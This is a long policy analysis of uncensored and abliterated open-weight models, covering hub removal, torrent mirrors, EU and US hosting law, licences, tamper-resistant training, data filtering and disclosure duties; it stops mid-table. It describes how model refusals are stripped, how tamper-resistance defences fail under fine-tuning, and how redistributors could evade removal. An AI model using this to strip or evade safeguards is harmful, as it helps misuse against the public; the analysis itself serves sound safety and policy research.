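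Hugging Face has its own reason to be cautious about banning models that help with hacking. After commercial models refused to analyse the attack on the company in July 2026, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) urged security teams to set up their own open model before they need one. That doesn't require a stripped model, but defenders and attackers ask for similar things, and a moderator reading a model card will often struggle to tell which group a security model is for.

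The International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes a position between the two. According to NPR, it says that hosting platforms can limit access to models specifically trained for harmful purposes. Hugging Face's written policy is already close to this. A hub could go a little further by also considering the parent model, with a stricter rule for stripped versions of the few most capable models than for the thousands of small ones. It would need an outside assessment, such as the one the US government published for GLM-5.3, to decide which parent models the stricter rule covers.

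### Does removing an account work?

The redistributor Triangle104 had made 11% of all the copies that 10a Labs found, but its 936 quantised copies have disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs doesn't say whether the hub or the account's owner removed them.

According to 10a Labs, copies of the models persist elsewhere. That is very likely, since Triangle104 mostly compressed other people's models, and other redistributors compressed many of the same ones. But 10a Labs didn't publish how many of the 936 models still had an equivalent online, so although the case shows that removing one account leaves many copies online, we don't know how many.

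10a Labs nevertheless calls redistributors the "narrowest point" of the supply. More than a thousand producers made the original models, while three accounts made 52% of the quantised copies. Acting against a few redistributors would therefore affect more of the models people can easily run than acting against the same number of producers.

The arithmetic supports this only up to a point. Without those three accounts, 3,959 of the 8,164 copies would remain, still more than one for each of the 3,471 originals. They wouldn't be evenly spread, so some obscure models would lose their only convenient version. The popular ones would keep several. If a hub finds and removes each copy with probability r, and there are n copies including the original, then

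chance that at least one copy survives = 1 − rⁿ

A removal campaign is least likely to eliminate its most important targets, because these have more copies. With r = 0.9, a model with three copies survives 27% of the time. Huihui-ai's models average more than nine outside copies each, so n is about 10 and the chance of survival is 65%.

That formula treats each copy as a separate search, but Hugging Face could remove a model and all its recorded descendants in one step, because most quantised copies name their parent in the base_model field. It could also block files that exactly match ones it has removed. Someone could avoid both measures in a few minutes by leaving the field empty and compressing the model slightly differently, but many redistributors use automated pipelines and might not bother.

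Deleting whole accounts is also imprecise. Removing RichardErkhov, one of the three, would delete about 70 other models for every uncensored one. Asking the account to stop converting models on a list would achieve nearly as much and do far less harm to everyone else. Mradermacher, the largest redistributor, takes requests from the public, so it could use the same list to turn down requests.

#### Replacement accounts

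A new account can take over a redistributor's work because it requires little skill, as free software converts a model with a few commands. The files aren't hard to store either. The most common model size, about 8 billion weights, takes up 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. At that size, one file for each of mradermacher's 2,905 copies would total about 12 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive.

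Some people already back up other developers' models on the hub itself. The account behind Hugging Face's *backups* page holds such copies, with a note asking the company not to delete it.

A replacement for mradermacher would take longer to rebuild the audience than the collection, because it would start without the busy request page and the name that users recognise. If a hub removed each replacement as it appeared, it could keep the supply scattered and harder to search, which would deter casual users more than determined ones.

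#### Other registries

Uncensored models are also available from Ollama, which runs its own catalogue. Of the GitHub applications that 10a Labs studied, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. If Hugging Face removed its uncensored models, people could still download the ones in Ollama's catalogue.

But Ollama is also a single organisation that controls its catalogue. If it dropped Dolphin, the model family behind 30% of those applications, it would probably inconvenience more developers than if Hugging Face removed any one redistributor. So at least two companies could each make a difference on their own, and 10a Labs' focus on redistributors understates Ollama's importance. The Chinese hubs ModelScope and Gitee are further alternatives, and American or European regulators would have less influence over them.

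#### File sharing

NPR reports that Weidmann is working to keep Heretic available to the public in case hubs take down abliterated models. Others want to do without hubs. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises a mirror of Hugging Face that no one can take down. The mirror uses torrents, which let users download pieces of a file from one another's computers instead of from a central server. Each file comes with a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, so users can confirm that the file matches the version on Hugging Face.

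The system looks much less permanent in practice. A torrent works only while at least one computer, called a seeder, is offering the complete file. The nine trending models on Pirate Face's front page had between zero and nine seeders each, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 765-gigabyte download, had one. If that seeder goes offline after Hugging Face deletes its copy, the torrent can no longer supply the file. The site's examples of models with more than a thousand seeders appear to be illustrations.

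Pirate Face also depends on the hub it is meant to replace. For now, people can submit only models that are already on Hugging Face, and the mirror covers only models under one of two permissive licences. A model that Hugging Face removes quickly may never reach the mirror, but anyone has time to copy one that stays up for months, so the speed of removal matters at least as much as its thoroughness.

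File sharing will probably keep the famous models available, but many of the rest will probably be lost. It is also less convenient than a search box and a download button, and growth in applications that use uncensored models has followed convenience more closely than supply. Removing models from the hubs is unlikely to stop a skilled criminal. It may well reduce how many other people get an uncensored model, though nobody has measured that effect.

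### What happened when Civitai changed its rules

Civitai's May 2025 ban on models made to depict real people is the best real example of a hub removing a whole category of models. The pressure came mainly from payment processors, not from a court or regulator. The processors could threaten Civitai's income without proving that any particular model was illegal.

Governments added to the pressure. The United States passed the Take It Down Act in the same month. In July 2025 Civitai blocked visitors from Britain because of the Online Safety Act, which requires sites with user uploads to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and to keep children away from pornography. Blocking a country is cheaper than complying with its law, but visitors can get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises their location.

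Civitai gave the original uploaders a short warning period before it removed the banned models. During that time, its users organised on Discord to save as many as they could, and they uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai's ban thus created a moderation problem for Hugging Face, which already had a rule against sexual content made without consent.

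This seems to have been a partial success. The Oxford study by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt had found almost 35,000 models of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai, and the 5,000 that reappeared on Hugging Face are about a seventh of that total. The two counts come from different searches, and people may have saved many more models privately or on other sites. Even so, a model of a minor Instagram user that only one person had made was less likely to be saved than a model of a film star, and that matters a great deal to the woman depicted.

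The ban might have worked better if there had been no notice period and the large hubs had acted together. Many platforms already compare uploaded images against shared lists of known child abuse pictures. A similar list of checksums for banned adapters would stop exact copies from moving between hubs, though anyone with a few photographs could still quickly train a new adapter.

Payment processors aren't ideal regulators. They act in their own commercial interests, publish little about their reasoning and offer no appeal to a novelist or researcher whose lawful model is taken down. They also have less influence over a hub like Hugging Face, which earns much of its money from business customers.

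### What European law requires of hosts

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, a host isn't liable for illegal content its users upload as long as it doesn't know about it. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the content or block access. The Act also bars governments from requiring a host to monitor everything its users upload.

A host must offer an easy way to report illegal content. The process for a model would work roughly like this:

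1. Someone sends a notice with the model's exact address, an explanation of why it is illegal and, in most cases, their name and email address.
2. If a careful host could see from the notice that the model is illegal, without a detailed legal examination, the host now counts as knowing about it.
3. The host decides, and removes the model promptly if it is illegal.
4. The host gives the uploader its reasons, and the uploader can challenge them.

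This works well for a Space that undresses people in photographs. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports the argument that the EU's ban on such systems would miss its target because the tools sit on a hub rather than in apps. The Digital Services Act closes part of that gap. Since the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, anyone can report such a Space as an illegal system, and Hugging Face risks liability if it ignores a good notice. A notice against an adapter is weaker, because it is unclear whether the ban covers adapters, and a host can reasonably say that the notice raises a difficult legal question.

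No EU law makes an abliterated chat model illegal in general, so a notice about one doesn't oblige Hugging Face to act. But the Act does require hosts to apply their own terms in a diligent, objective and proportionate way. Removing one model for offensive hacking while leaving up others with similar descriptions is hard to reconcile with that requirement, unless the company has reasons it hasn't made public. Hugging Face has to give its reasons to the uploader, so it could comply without telling journalists anything.

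A host can lose its protection by playing an active part in the content, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that indexing and recommending uploads isn't enough to count as active. When a hub runs a Space, it also supplies the computer on which any abuse happens, and no court has decided whether that is still hosting.

Data protection law may prove stricter. In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled against Russmedia, the owner of a Romanian classified-advertising site where someone had posted a false advertisement for a woman's sexual services, using her photographs. The court held that such a site must identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them and check that the advertiser is the person shown or has that person's consent. It also held that the legal protection for hosts doesn't exempt the site from these duties. A victim could argue that the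 same duties apply to a hub page offering an adapter for generating sexual content depicting a named woman, in which case the hub would have to check such pages before publication instead of removing them afterwards. The argument is untested, and a free model hub differs from an advertising site.

France has begun to test how far these duties go. In July 2026 Hugging Face was the subject of a French referral to both the European Commission and Arcom, the media regulator that enforces the Digital Services Act in France. A referral is a request to investigate, not a finding that the company broke the law.

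Arcom may be more important than the Commission, which directly supervises only very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must also assess and reduce the wider risks that their services create. Hugging Face had 18 million registered users worldwide in September, so it would need a great many visitors without accounts, who also count, to reach the threshold. National regulators supervise smaller platforms, and Hugging Face has an office in Paris. Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

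### What American law requires of hosts

American hosts have broader protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Unlike the European rule, this protection generally continues after a complaint, so if a victim tells an American hub about a harmful model and the hub does nothing, the victim usually still can't sue it for hosting the model. The same section also protects a hub that removes material in good faith.

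Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims, and it doesn't protect a company that helped to create the harmful information. Weights that a stranger uploads probably count as someone else's information, although courts haven't squarely decided this. An image that a Space produces on the hub's own hardware is a harder case. The user supplied the photograph and the request, and the publisher supplied the model, but the hub did the computing, so a victim could argue that the hub helped to create the image.

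The Take It Down Act creates a narrower duty. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' content have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the Act, which covers AI-generated images. On a hub, it could apply to the sample pictures that publishers post to advertise a model. It doesn't require the hub to remove the model, so an adapter could remain available for download after the person shown had every sample deleted.

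California has gone further with a duty aimed specifically at model hubs. From 1 January 2027, AB 853, passed in 2025, bars sites that offer the weights or source code of generative AI systems for download from knowingly making available a system that doesn't put the state's required hidden marks in its output. SB 1000 has since rewritten much of the surrounding Act, so the details may have changed.

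As passed, the duty is unusual because it holds the hub responsible for a property of the model rather than for what someone did with it. It could lead a hub to ask every publisher of an image model whether the output carries a mark. But the duty depends on what the hub knows, so a cautious company has some reason not to check. It also ignores whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a hub could comply by removing a harmless image model that doesn't mark its output while keeping one that undresses people and marks the results. Hubs might also challenge the duty, since Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws.

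### What Nvidia's purchase may change

The chip company Nvidia has agreed to pay about $12.9 billion for Hugging Face. In the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would remain an open platform and support open models "from every model builder". He also said Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, but he didn't mention the site's content rules.

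Under Nvidia, the hub could no longer plausibly cite cost as a reason not to test. A refusal test on every new upload would cost an estimated $1.4 million a year, about 0.01% of the purchase price, and Nvidia makes the chips the test would run on. Nvidia also has more to lose from a scandal. It needs export licences from the US government and sells to companies that care about their reputations, so it may take a complaint from a senator or a large customer more seriously than the hub did as an independent start-up.

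Nvidia has a commercial reason to avoid stricter rules, though. People who download open models need chips to run them, and a hub with fewer models attracts fewer users. Some users already distrust the deal. In the discussion on Hugging Face, one predicted slower downloads, hidden search results and new terms of service, and another was building a registry that uses torrents. If stricter rules drove many of these users away, Hugging Face could not add warnings to the models they published elsewhere, gate access to them or trace their parent models.

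Few people have volunteered to seed the alternatives, so most probably won't leave over the loss of some hacking models. Nvidia therefore has considerable room to enforce the existing policy more consistently. Its promise to support every model builder doesn't oblige it to host every derivative of their models.

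## What can be asked of the developer of the parent model?

The developer of a parent model is usually a named company, and it can act before anyone else has a copy. It can put conditions in the licence and train the model so that later changes do less damage. Licence conditions have had little visible effect on derivatives. Training can keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model even after heavy modification, but no method yet makes refusals last against someone determined to remove them.

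### Permissive licences and use policies

A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, change and republish a model for any purpose as long as they keep the legal notices. Apache 2.0 also requires them to add a notice to any file they change. Neither licence restricts harmful uses.

Other developers add a use policy and require publishers to pass it on. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover Gemma models older than Gemma 4, require anyone who distributes a derivative to include Google's use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in any agreement governing that derivative. The restrictions prohibit illegal uses and a separate list of other uses, which includes sexual chatbots, according to Laufer and colleagues. If a publisher breaks the terms, Google can end the licence, and the publisher must then delete every copy of Gemma and its derivatives.

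Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) similarly requires publishers to include a copy of the agreement with any derivative and to follow Meta's Acceptable Use Policy, which forbids deliberately removing safety measures. Publishing an abliterated Llama 3.2 model therefore appears to break the licence, whatever people use it for. A derivative's name must also begin with "Llama", which would identify the parent family even if the publisher left the hub's base_model field empty. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* still requires publishers to follow the use policy.

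Google has since dropped its use policy for new Gemma models. It released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in April 2026, and Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) explains that developers wanted clear, familiar terms. By then, people had made more than 100,000 variants of Gemma. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, wrote its own licence, but the special terms that Willison quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) are commercial. A business that sells access to AI models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million in 12 months.

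### Licences loosen down the family tree

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parent and child models across 320,065 recorded links on Hugging Face. The licence changed in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000 cases, mostly from restrictive terms to looser ones. When a Gemma derivative dropped the Gemma licence, its publisher most often labelled it Apache 2.0 or MIT.

Some parents' terms allow these changes, but the Gemma terms don't let a publisher drop the use restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the appeal of openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Carelessness probably explains some of the changes too, since a hobbyist may pick a familiar licence from a menu without reading the parent's.

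Use policies also cover only a small part of what people download. Longpre and colleagues found that, among the most popular models, licences with an acceptable use policy accounted for 14.5% of downloads in 2023 and 9.7% in both 2024 and 2025. In 2025, 55.1% of downloads were of models whose licences allow open use, and 31.2% were of models with no documented licence. These figures predate Gemma 4, so the share under use policies may have fallen further.

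### Do developers enforce their terms?

It is unclear whether any developer has enforced a use policy against a community publisher. A developer can write privately to the publisher or the hub, so a successful case might leave no public record. In one well-known action, in March 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a tool for downloading leaked weights of the first LLaMA model, but it complained about unauthorised distribution, not harmful use.

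Developers probably rarely enforce their model licences, because many people break them openly, including the operators of nearly half of the paid services that Lin and colleagues linked to uncensored models.

A developer that wanted to sue would have to find the publisher, who may be anonymous. A lawsuit against someone further down the chain could also fail, because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who downloads a Gemma derivative labelled "MIT" may never have seen Google's terms. Copyright doesn't depend on agreement, but whether it protects model weights is unsettled, since American law requires a human author and an automated process produces the weights.

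If copyright protects model weights, sending the hub a copyright notice would be more practical than suing. The developer wouldn't need to identify the publisher, and Section 230 doesn't protect hosts from intellectual property claims. Meta would therefore have a stronger legal basis for asking Hugging Face to remove Llama models stripped of their refusals than most victims of those models have. Google can't use such a notice against a Gemma 4 derivative merely because someone removed its refusals.

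However, more enforcement would make research harder. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that some major developers already use legal terms or technical obstacles that hinder good-faith safety testing. A scientist who removes a model's refusals in order to study them could receive the same notice as someone who publishes a ransomware tool.

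### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards survive later changes to the weights. In one approach, the developer simulates attacks during training, such as short rounds of harmful fine-tuning, and adjusts the model until it still refuses afterwards. In another, called circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that harmful material disrupts its internal activations and it cannot give a useful answer.

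These defences have done much worse in outside tests than in tests by their inventors. Casper and colleagues report in a review that inventors often say their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last only several hundred fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

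In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B that other teams had hardened against tampering. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering, searched for the most damaging settings of each, and excluded settings that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by more than 10%. They rated the tampered models' answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were. The worst-case score was above 0.74 for every model, including the hardened ones.

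A hardened model may also lose its protection by accident. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that circuit breaking quickly failed when protected models were fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text. A hobbyist with no interest in dangerous subjects could remove the protection this way without noticing.

### Leaving dangerous material out

With data filtering, the developer removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, rather than training the model to refuse to share it. Abliteration can remove such a model's refusals, but it can't supply the missing knowledge.

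O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They wanted the models not to learn facts related to biological weapons, so they filtered the data in two steps:

1. A program searched every document for a list of specialist terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight through.
2. A small AI model read the rest and removed those it judged to be about dangerous biology.

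Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the second step and discarded every document containing two or more of the terms. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

They then tried to teach the models the missing material. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, the filtered models were still more than ten times as resistant as models with the other defences tested. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia didn't restore the knowledge at all.

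That is a large improvement, but the computing power for such an attack is cheap. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or $100 to $170 at an assumed $3 to $5 per chip-hour. The larger obstacle is finding good training material. The dataset used in the attack belongs to a collection that cost more than $200,000 to build, including its tests, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to assemble. But only one person has to overcome this obstacle, because everyone else can download the retrained model if that person publishes it.

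Filtering also fails if the user supplies the information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a prompt with a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The experiments were also limited in that the models were small, had no training as assistants, and answered multiple-choice questions, which test knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack.

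Filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents might remove less of the useful material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that this gave a better balance between blocking dangerous knowledge and keeping the rest, and that it became more effective as models grew. But the paper calls filtering a "blunt instrument" and warns that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

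### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is harder to filter out of training data than biological weapons because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering can separate harmful hacking knowledge from what defenders need. Moonshot provided some evidence on this question in October 2026, when it removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights.

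*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version of the model trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% and Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the older model. The released model remained strong at coding, scoring 65.7% on one test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

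Filtering may still work against hacking ability, despite the small drop. K3.1 Pro builds on K3 with further training, and removing material at that stage can't erase what K3 had already learned. A model that can write and analyse complex software may also work out many attacks for itself. Moonshot's scores don't show how easily someone could restore the lost ability by fine-tuning, which matters most for derivatives.

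The cuts also did little to limit what is available to attackers. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so someone who wants a hacking model can use that one instead. One developer's restraint has a limited effect unless its competitors also hold back.

Refusals may not have been much of an obstacle in Moonshot's models anyway. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the original K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations when government evaluators tested it. Developers can fix these weak refusals without new science, though the fix would still be easy to remove.

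### The case for developer responsibility

The argument for holding developers responsible starts from the fact that stripping is predictable, since thousands of stripped models are already online. Moonshot planned to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November, and an account called Audnai had an unrestricted version online that month. A developer that releases a capable model therefore knows that it is, in effect, releasing the stripped version too.

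The developer is also the only party that can filter the parent model's training data, and doing so once affects every later derivative. It usually has more money than the people who modify its models. Yet current licences shift the risk onto those people. Meta's licence makes users responsible for compensating Meta if someone sues it over their use of Llama, though that promise is worth little from an anonymous hobbyist. Victims who never agreed to the licence aren't bound by it.

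New York's highest court has faced a similar question with machinery. In 1980, it considered a moulding machine that injured a worker's hand after the owner had cut a hole in its safety gate. The court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for the design, even though it had reason to expect the change. In 1998, in a case about a meat grinder whose safety guard someone had removed, the court held that a manufacturer that can foresee such a change may still have a duty to warn people about the danger. Free model weights may not count as a product in the same way, but the two cases distinguish responsibility for someone else's modification from responsibility for what the developer knew and failed to disclose.

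### Would it end open release?

Holding developers fully responsible for every derivative would probably lead most companies to stop releasing open weights. A developer can't recall its weights or see who is using them, so it couldn't limit the risk or insure against it. Requiring a model's refusals to survive modification would have much the same effect, because none of the 21 models in TamperBench could meet that standard.

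The public would lose a good deal if developers released fewer open-weight models. Casper and colleagues credit open weights with spreading access to AI and allowing independent research, such as outside safety studies of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. A national rule restricting releases might also drive out domestic developers without much reducing the supply of stripped models, since Chinese models are the parents of about half of new stripped repositories.

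These are good reasons to reject unlimited liability, but much weaker reasons to reject a duty to test. Before release, a developer could strip its own model, measure what the result can do and publish the findings. Stripping is cheap even for very large models, and adding thorough testing would still be a small expense for a company that trains them. If the results were alarming, the developer could filter the training data and retrain, give security teams early access, or keep the weights private.

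Few developers report doing anything like this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded language model families released in 2025. The documentation for six mentioned filtering or otherwise selecting data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model, gpt-oss, could do after tampering, and no developer mentioned tamper-resistant training. Developers may do more than they report, but regulators and customers can't rely on unpublished tests.

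### What filtering costs and what it can't prevent

Filtering also removes useful knowledge. The stricter filter that O'Brien and colleagues tried discarded 8.4% of the documents in the main training data, many of them harmless. A vaccine researcher may need the virology that a filter takes out. The researcher can get some of it back by giving the model the relevant papers, just as an attacker can. This helps less in security work, where a defender may need a model that recognises an unfamiliar attack without being told what to look for.

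A more basic limitation is that many harms need no rare knowledge. A language model that can write a polite letter from a bank can also write a fraudulent one. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text from the training data didn't consistently make models better at resisting harmful fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime.

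This makes it reasonable to ask developers to filter their training data if their models could help with biological weapons, and perhaps with advanced hacking. Filtering does little to protect a woman whose photograph someone wants to turn into a sexual image. The developer of an image model can leave out explicit pictures, but those are easy to find, and a user can quickly train an adapter on them.

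## Can disclosure duties bind anonymous and hobbyist publishers without chilling open research?

A disclosure duty can bind an anonymous publisher if a hub imposes it, because the hub can refuse an upload without knowing who the uploader is. A law that applied directly to every publisher would mostly bind those who use their real names. Whether either would discourage research probably depends on how much work disclosure takes and whether publishers must prove who they are.

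### What publishers would have to say

A useful declaration could consist of four questions:

1. Which model or models did you start from?
2. How did you change them (for example, by fine-tuning, merging, abliteration or compression)?
3. Did you deliberately change how often the model refuses requests?
4. How have you tested its refusals since, and what did you find?

"I haven't tested them" should be an acceptable answer to the last question. Otherwise a hobbyist would have to pay for a test or invent one. Someone who accidentally damaged a model's refusals would truthfully answer "no" to the third question, so users would have to rely on the answer to the fourth for a warning.

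Answers to the second question would supply information that is often missing from model metadata. 10a Labs found no sign of the technique in the metadata of 21% of the original stripped models it counted. For another 17%, it could tell that the publisher had used abliteration but not which tool.

Software could fill in much of the form. A merging program could list the models it combined and carry over a "yes" to the third question from any of them. A redistributor could copy the original publisher's answers, or enter "unknown" if there were none.

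California's training-data law, AB 2013, already requires a longer list of disclosures. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a system for public use (reproduced in Counsel Stack, 2026). Developers must cover twelve topics, such as who owns the datasets, how large they are and when the data was collected, but none of the topics is refusals. The bill requires developers to post all this on their own websites (California Legislature, 2024), but many hobbyists don't have one.

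Hugging Face gains roughly 2,500 models each day, so even a five-minute form would take their publishers about 208 hours a day in total. If software filled in the first two answers and the rest took a minute, the total would be about 42 hours.

### Four ways to impose the duty

| Design | Who checks the answers | What happens after a false answer | What a publisher abroad can ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
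| A law covering every publisher | A regulator | A fine, if the regulator can find the publisher | Nearly everything, unless they have money or business in the country |
| A declaration at upload | The hub | The hub corrects the label, removes the model or closes the account | Nothing on that hub, but they can move to another |
| Identity known to the hub but hidden from the public | The hub, or a company that checks documents for it | The same, and a court can order the hub to name the publisher | Any lawsuit or fine that their own country won't enforce |
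| A duty above a threshold | Whoever enforces the duty | The same as without a threshold, but with more time to check each model | The same as without a threshold |

A law covering every publisher would be hard to enforce fairly. A regulator facing thousands of new models a day would pursue the publishers it could find, who are the ones who put their names on their work. That would give everyone else a reason to use a pseudonym. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, noted that the state had not yet enforced AB 2013, which had taken effect only a few weeks earlier.

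Under a declaration at upload, the hub could check answers with the parentage and refusal tests described earlier. It wouldn't have to check every model. If it audits a random share *a* of uploads, and an account gives *k* false answers that an audit would detect, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

With a 5% audit, an account that lies once has a 5% chance of getting caught, while one that lies 50 times has a 92% chance. Auditing 5% of uploads would cost about $70,000 a year, based on the earlier estimate of $1.4 million for testing all of them. Audits would work best against prolific accounts, which also have an audience to lose, but would do little about someone who opens a new account for each model.

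The declaration would fail if honest answers led to removal, which is already a worry after the GLM-5.3 case. A hub that wants truthful answers has to punish a false "no" more severely than a true "yes", though it can still remove models that break its other rules.

Identity checks matter most when a victim needs someone to sue. If an anonymous user posts an adapter for making sexual images of a named woman, deleting the page doesn't compensate her. The EU's Digital Services Act sets a precedent for such checks by requiring online marketplaces to collect and check business sellers' details before letting them trade.

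A hub's store of publishers' identity documents would be a target for attackers, and one got into some of Hugging Face's internal data and credentials in July 2026. A separate company could check the documents and give the hub only a reference number, but that would move the risk to the other company. Some publishers also have lawful reasons to stay anonymous, such as the risk of losing a job over erotic fiction or being punished by their government for dissent.

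A download threshold could determine which publishers the other designs cover. Starting the duty at 200 lifetime downloads would exempt about 86% of the models on Hugging Face, based on the hub's summer 2026 figures. But the duty would begin only after people had started downloading the model, and a publisher could stay below the threshold by splitting downloads between several copies. Counting downloads by publisher account would make this evasion harder.

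A capability threshold could apply from the moment of upload, because it would depend on the parent model. It fits the earlier finding that a ready-made stripped copy saves attackers the most when the parent is large and capable. The American cases below suggest that a commercial threshold is the easiest to defend in court, but it would miss most producers, who seem to be individuals giving models away.

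### A student with fifty downloads

Suppose a student fine-tunes a small chat model on doctor-patient conversations, unknowingly weakens its refusals and gets fifty downloads. A disclosure law covering every publisher would apply to the student, who has probably never heard of it. A regulator is unlikely to pursue the student, but could easily find them through the university's name on the model card.

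The student could complete a declaration honestly in a few minutes and still not know about the damage. If the hub tested the model at upload, it could tell the student that the model now complies with many more harmful requests. The student could then repair it with a few dozen safety examples, which were enough in the experiments by Guo and colleagues.

An identity check would achieve almost nothing, since nobody has a reason to pursue the student, and it might stop them from publishing. A threshold of 200 downloads or commercial use would exempt them. Nobody would then warn the student, but that loss is tolerable when the model has fifty users and a small parent model. It would be less tolerable if the parent were a model like GLM-5.3, which is why there should also be a capability threshold.

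### A redistributor with 2,905 models

Mradermacher, an account that repackages models, published 2,905 stripped models over the period that 10a Labs studied, or about 112 a month. Its process is partly automated, so a disclosure duty would mean changing the program once to copy the original publisher's answers into each form. Filling in a five-minute form by hand for every model would have taken about 242 hours.

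A national law would be hard to enforce against this account, because the team behind it may live in several countries. A regulator might find one member who had nothing to do with the model.

Hugging Face has much more influence, because mradermacher would lose its audience if the site closed its account. Mradermacher didn't remove the refusals itself, so it is fair to require only that it pass on what it knows. An identity check would let police or a victim contact the team, but users would learn nothing about the models from it.

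The choice of threshold matters most in this case. If the hub counted downloads per model, many of the 2,905 copies might be exempt. If it counted them per account, mradermacher would be far above any sensible limit, since it received about a fifth of all downloads in Sokhansanj's census. A commercial threshold would probably exempt mradermacher, the largest single supplier of stripped models, because it gives its files away.

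### A company that commissions a stripped model

An ordinary disclosure law would work well for Venice.ai, the company that commissioned a stripped model from Dolphin's creator. A regulator could easily find Venice and ask to see the test behind the 2.2% refusal rate it claims for the model. The law would have to cover whoever commissions a model as well as whoever uploads it, or a company could avoid the duty by having a freelancer publish the model.

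A declaration at upload would cover the downloadable version. It would also cover the 73 repackaged copies if redistributors passed the answers on. It wouldn't cover access through Venice's service, which charges $0.20 per million input tokens for an uncensored model. Venice's identity is already public, and a commercial threshold would include the company from the start.

Disclosure alone would change little about how people use this model, since Venice already advertises it as uncensored. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that use the company's service or the commissioned model, including at least one clone of the criminal chatbot WormGPT. The clone's maker presumably chose the model because it doesn't refuse requests.

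Because no single design handles all three cases, the most promising approach combines a short declaration at upload for everyone, tests for accounts above a download threshold and for derivatives of the most capable models, and a legal duty for businesses. Identity checks could be limited to the few categories in which victims are likely to need someone to sue, such as adapters that depict real people.

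### Anonymous speech in American law

American law affects this choice because Hugging Face is an American company and the First Amendment protects anonymous speech. The leading case is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* (1995), in which the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a $100 fine that Ohio had imposed on Margaret McIntyre for leaving her name off some of the leaflets she handed out against a school tax. The court called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority", according to a summary by the FEC, the US election regulator.

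McIntyre's leaflets were political speech, which American courts protect most strongly. A file of weights is very different from a political leaflet, although a model card could contain a political argument. None of the four questions in the declaration requires a name, so the case is mainly an obstacle to laws that force publishers to identify themselves publicly.

A law that required publishers to identify themselves only to the hub would have a better chance of surviving a court challenge. In 1999 the Supreme Court struck down a Colorado rule that people collecting petition signatures wear name badges. The Court contrasted the badges with the sworn statements that collectors already had to file with the state, which identified them without exposing them to harassment on the street.

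The First Amendment restricts only governments, so a publisher would have no First Amendment claim if Hugging Face decided on its own to ask for a declaration or a passport.

### When can a government require disclosure?

Forcing someone to state facts also regulates speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that American courts use.

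| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law; few laws pass |
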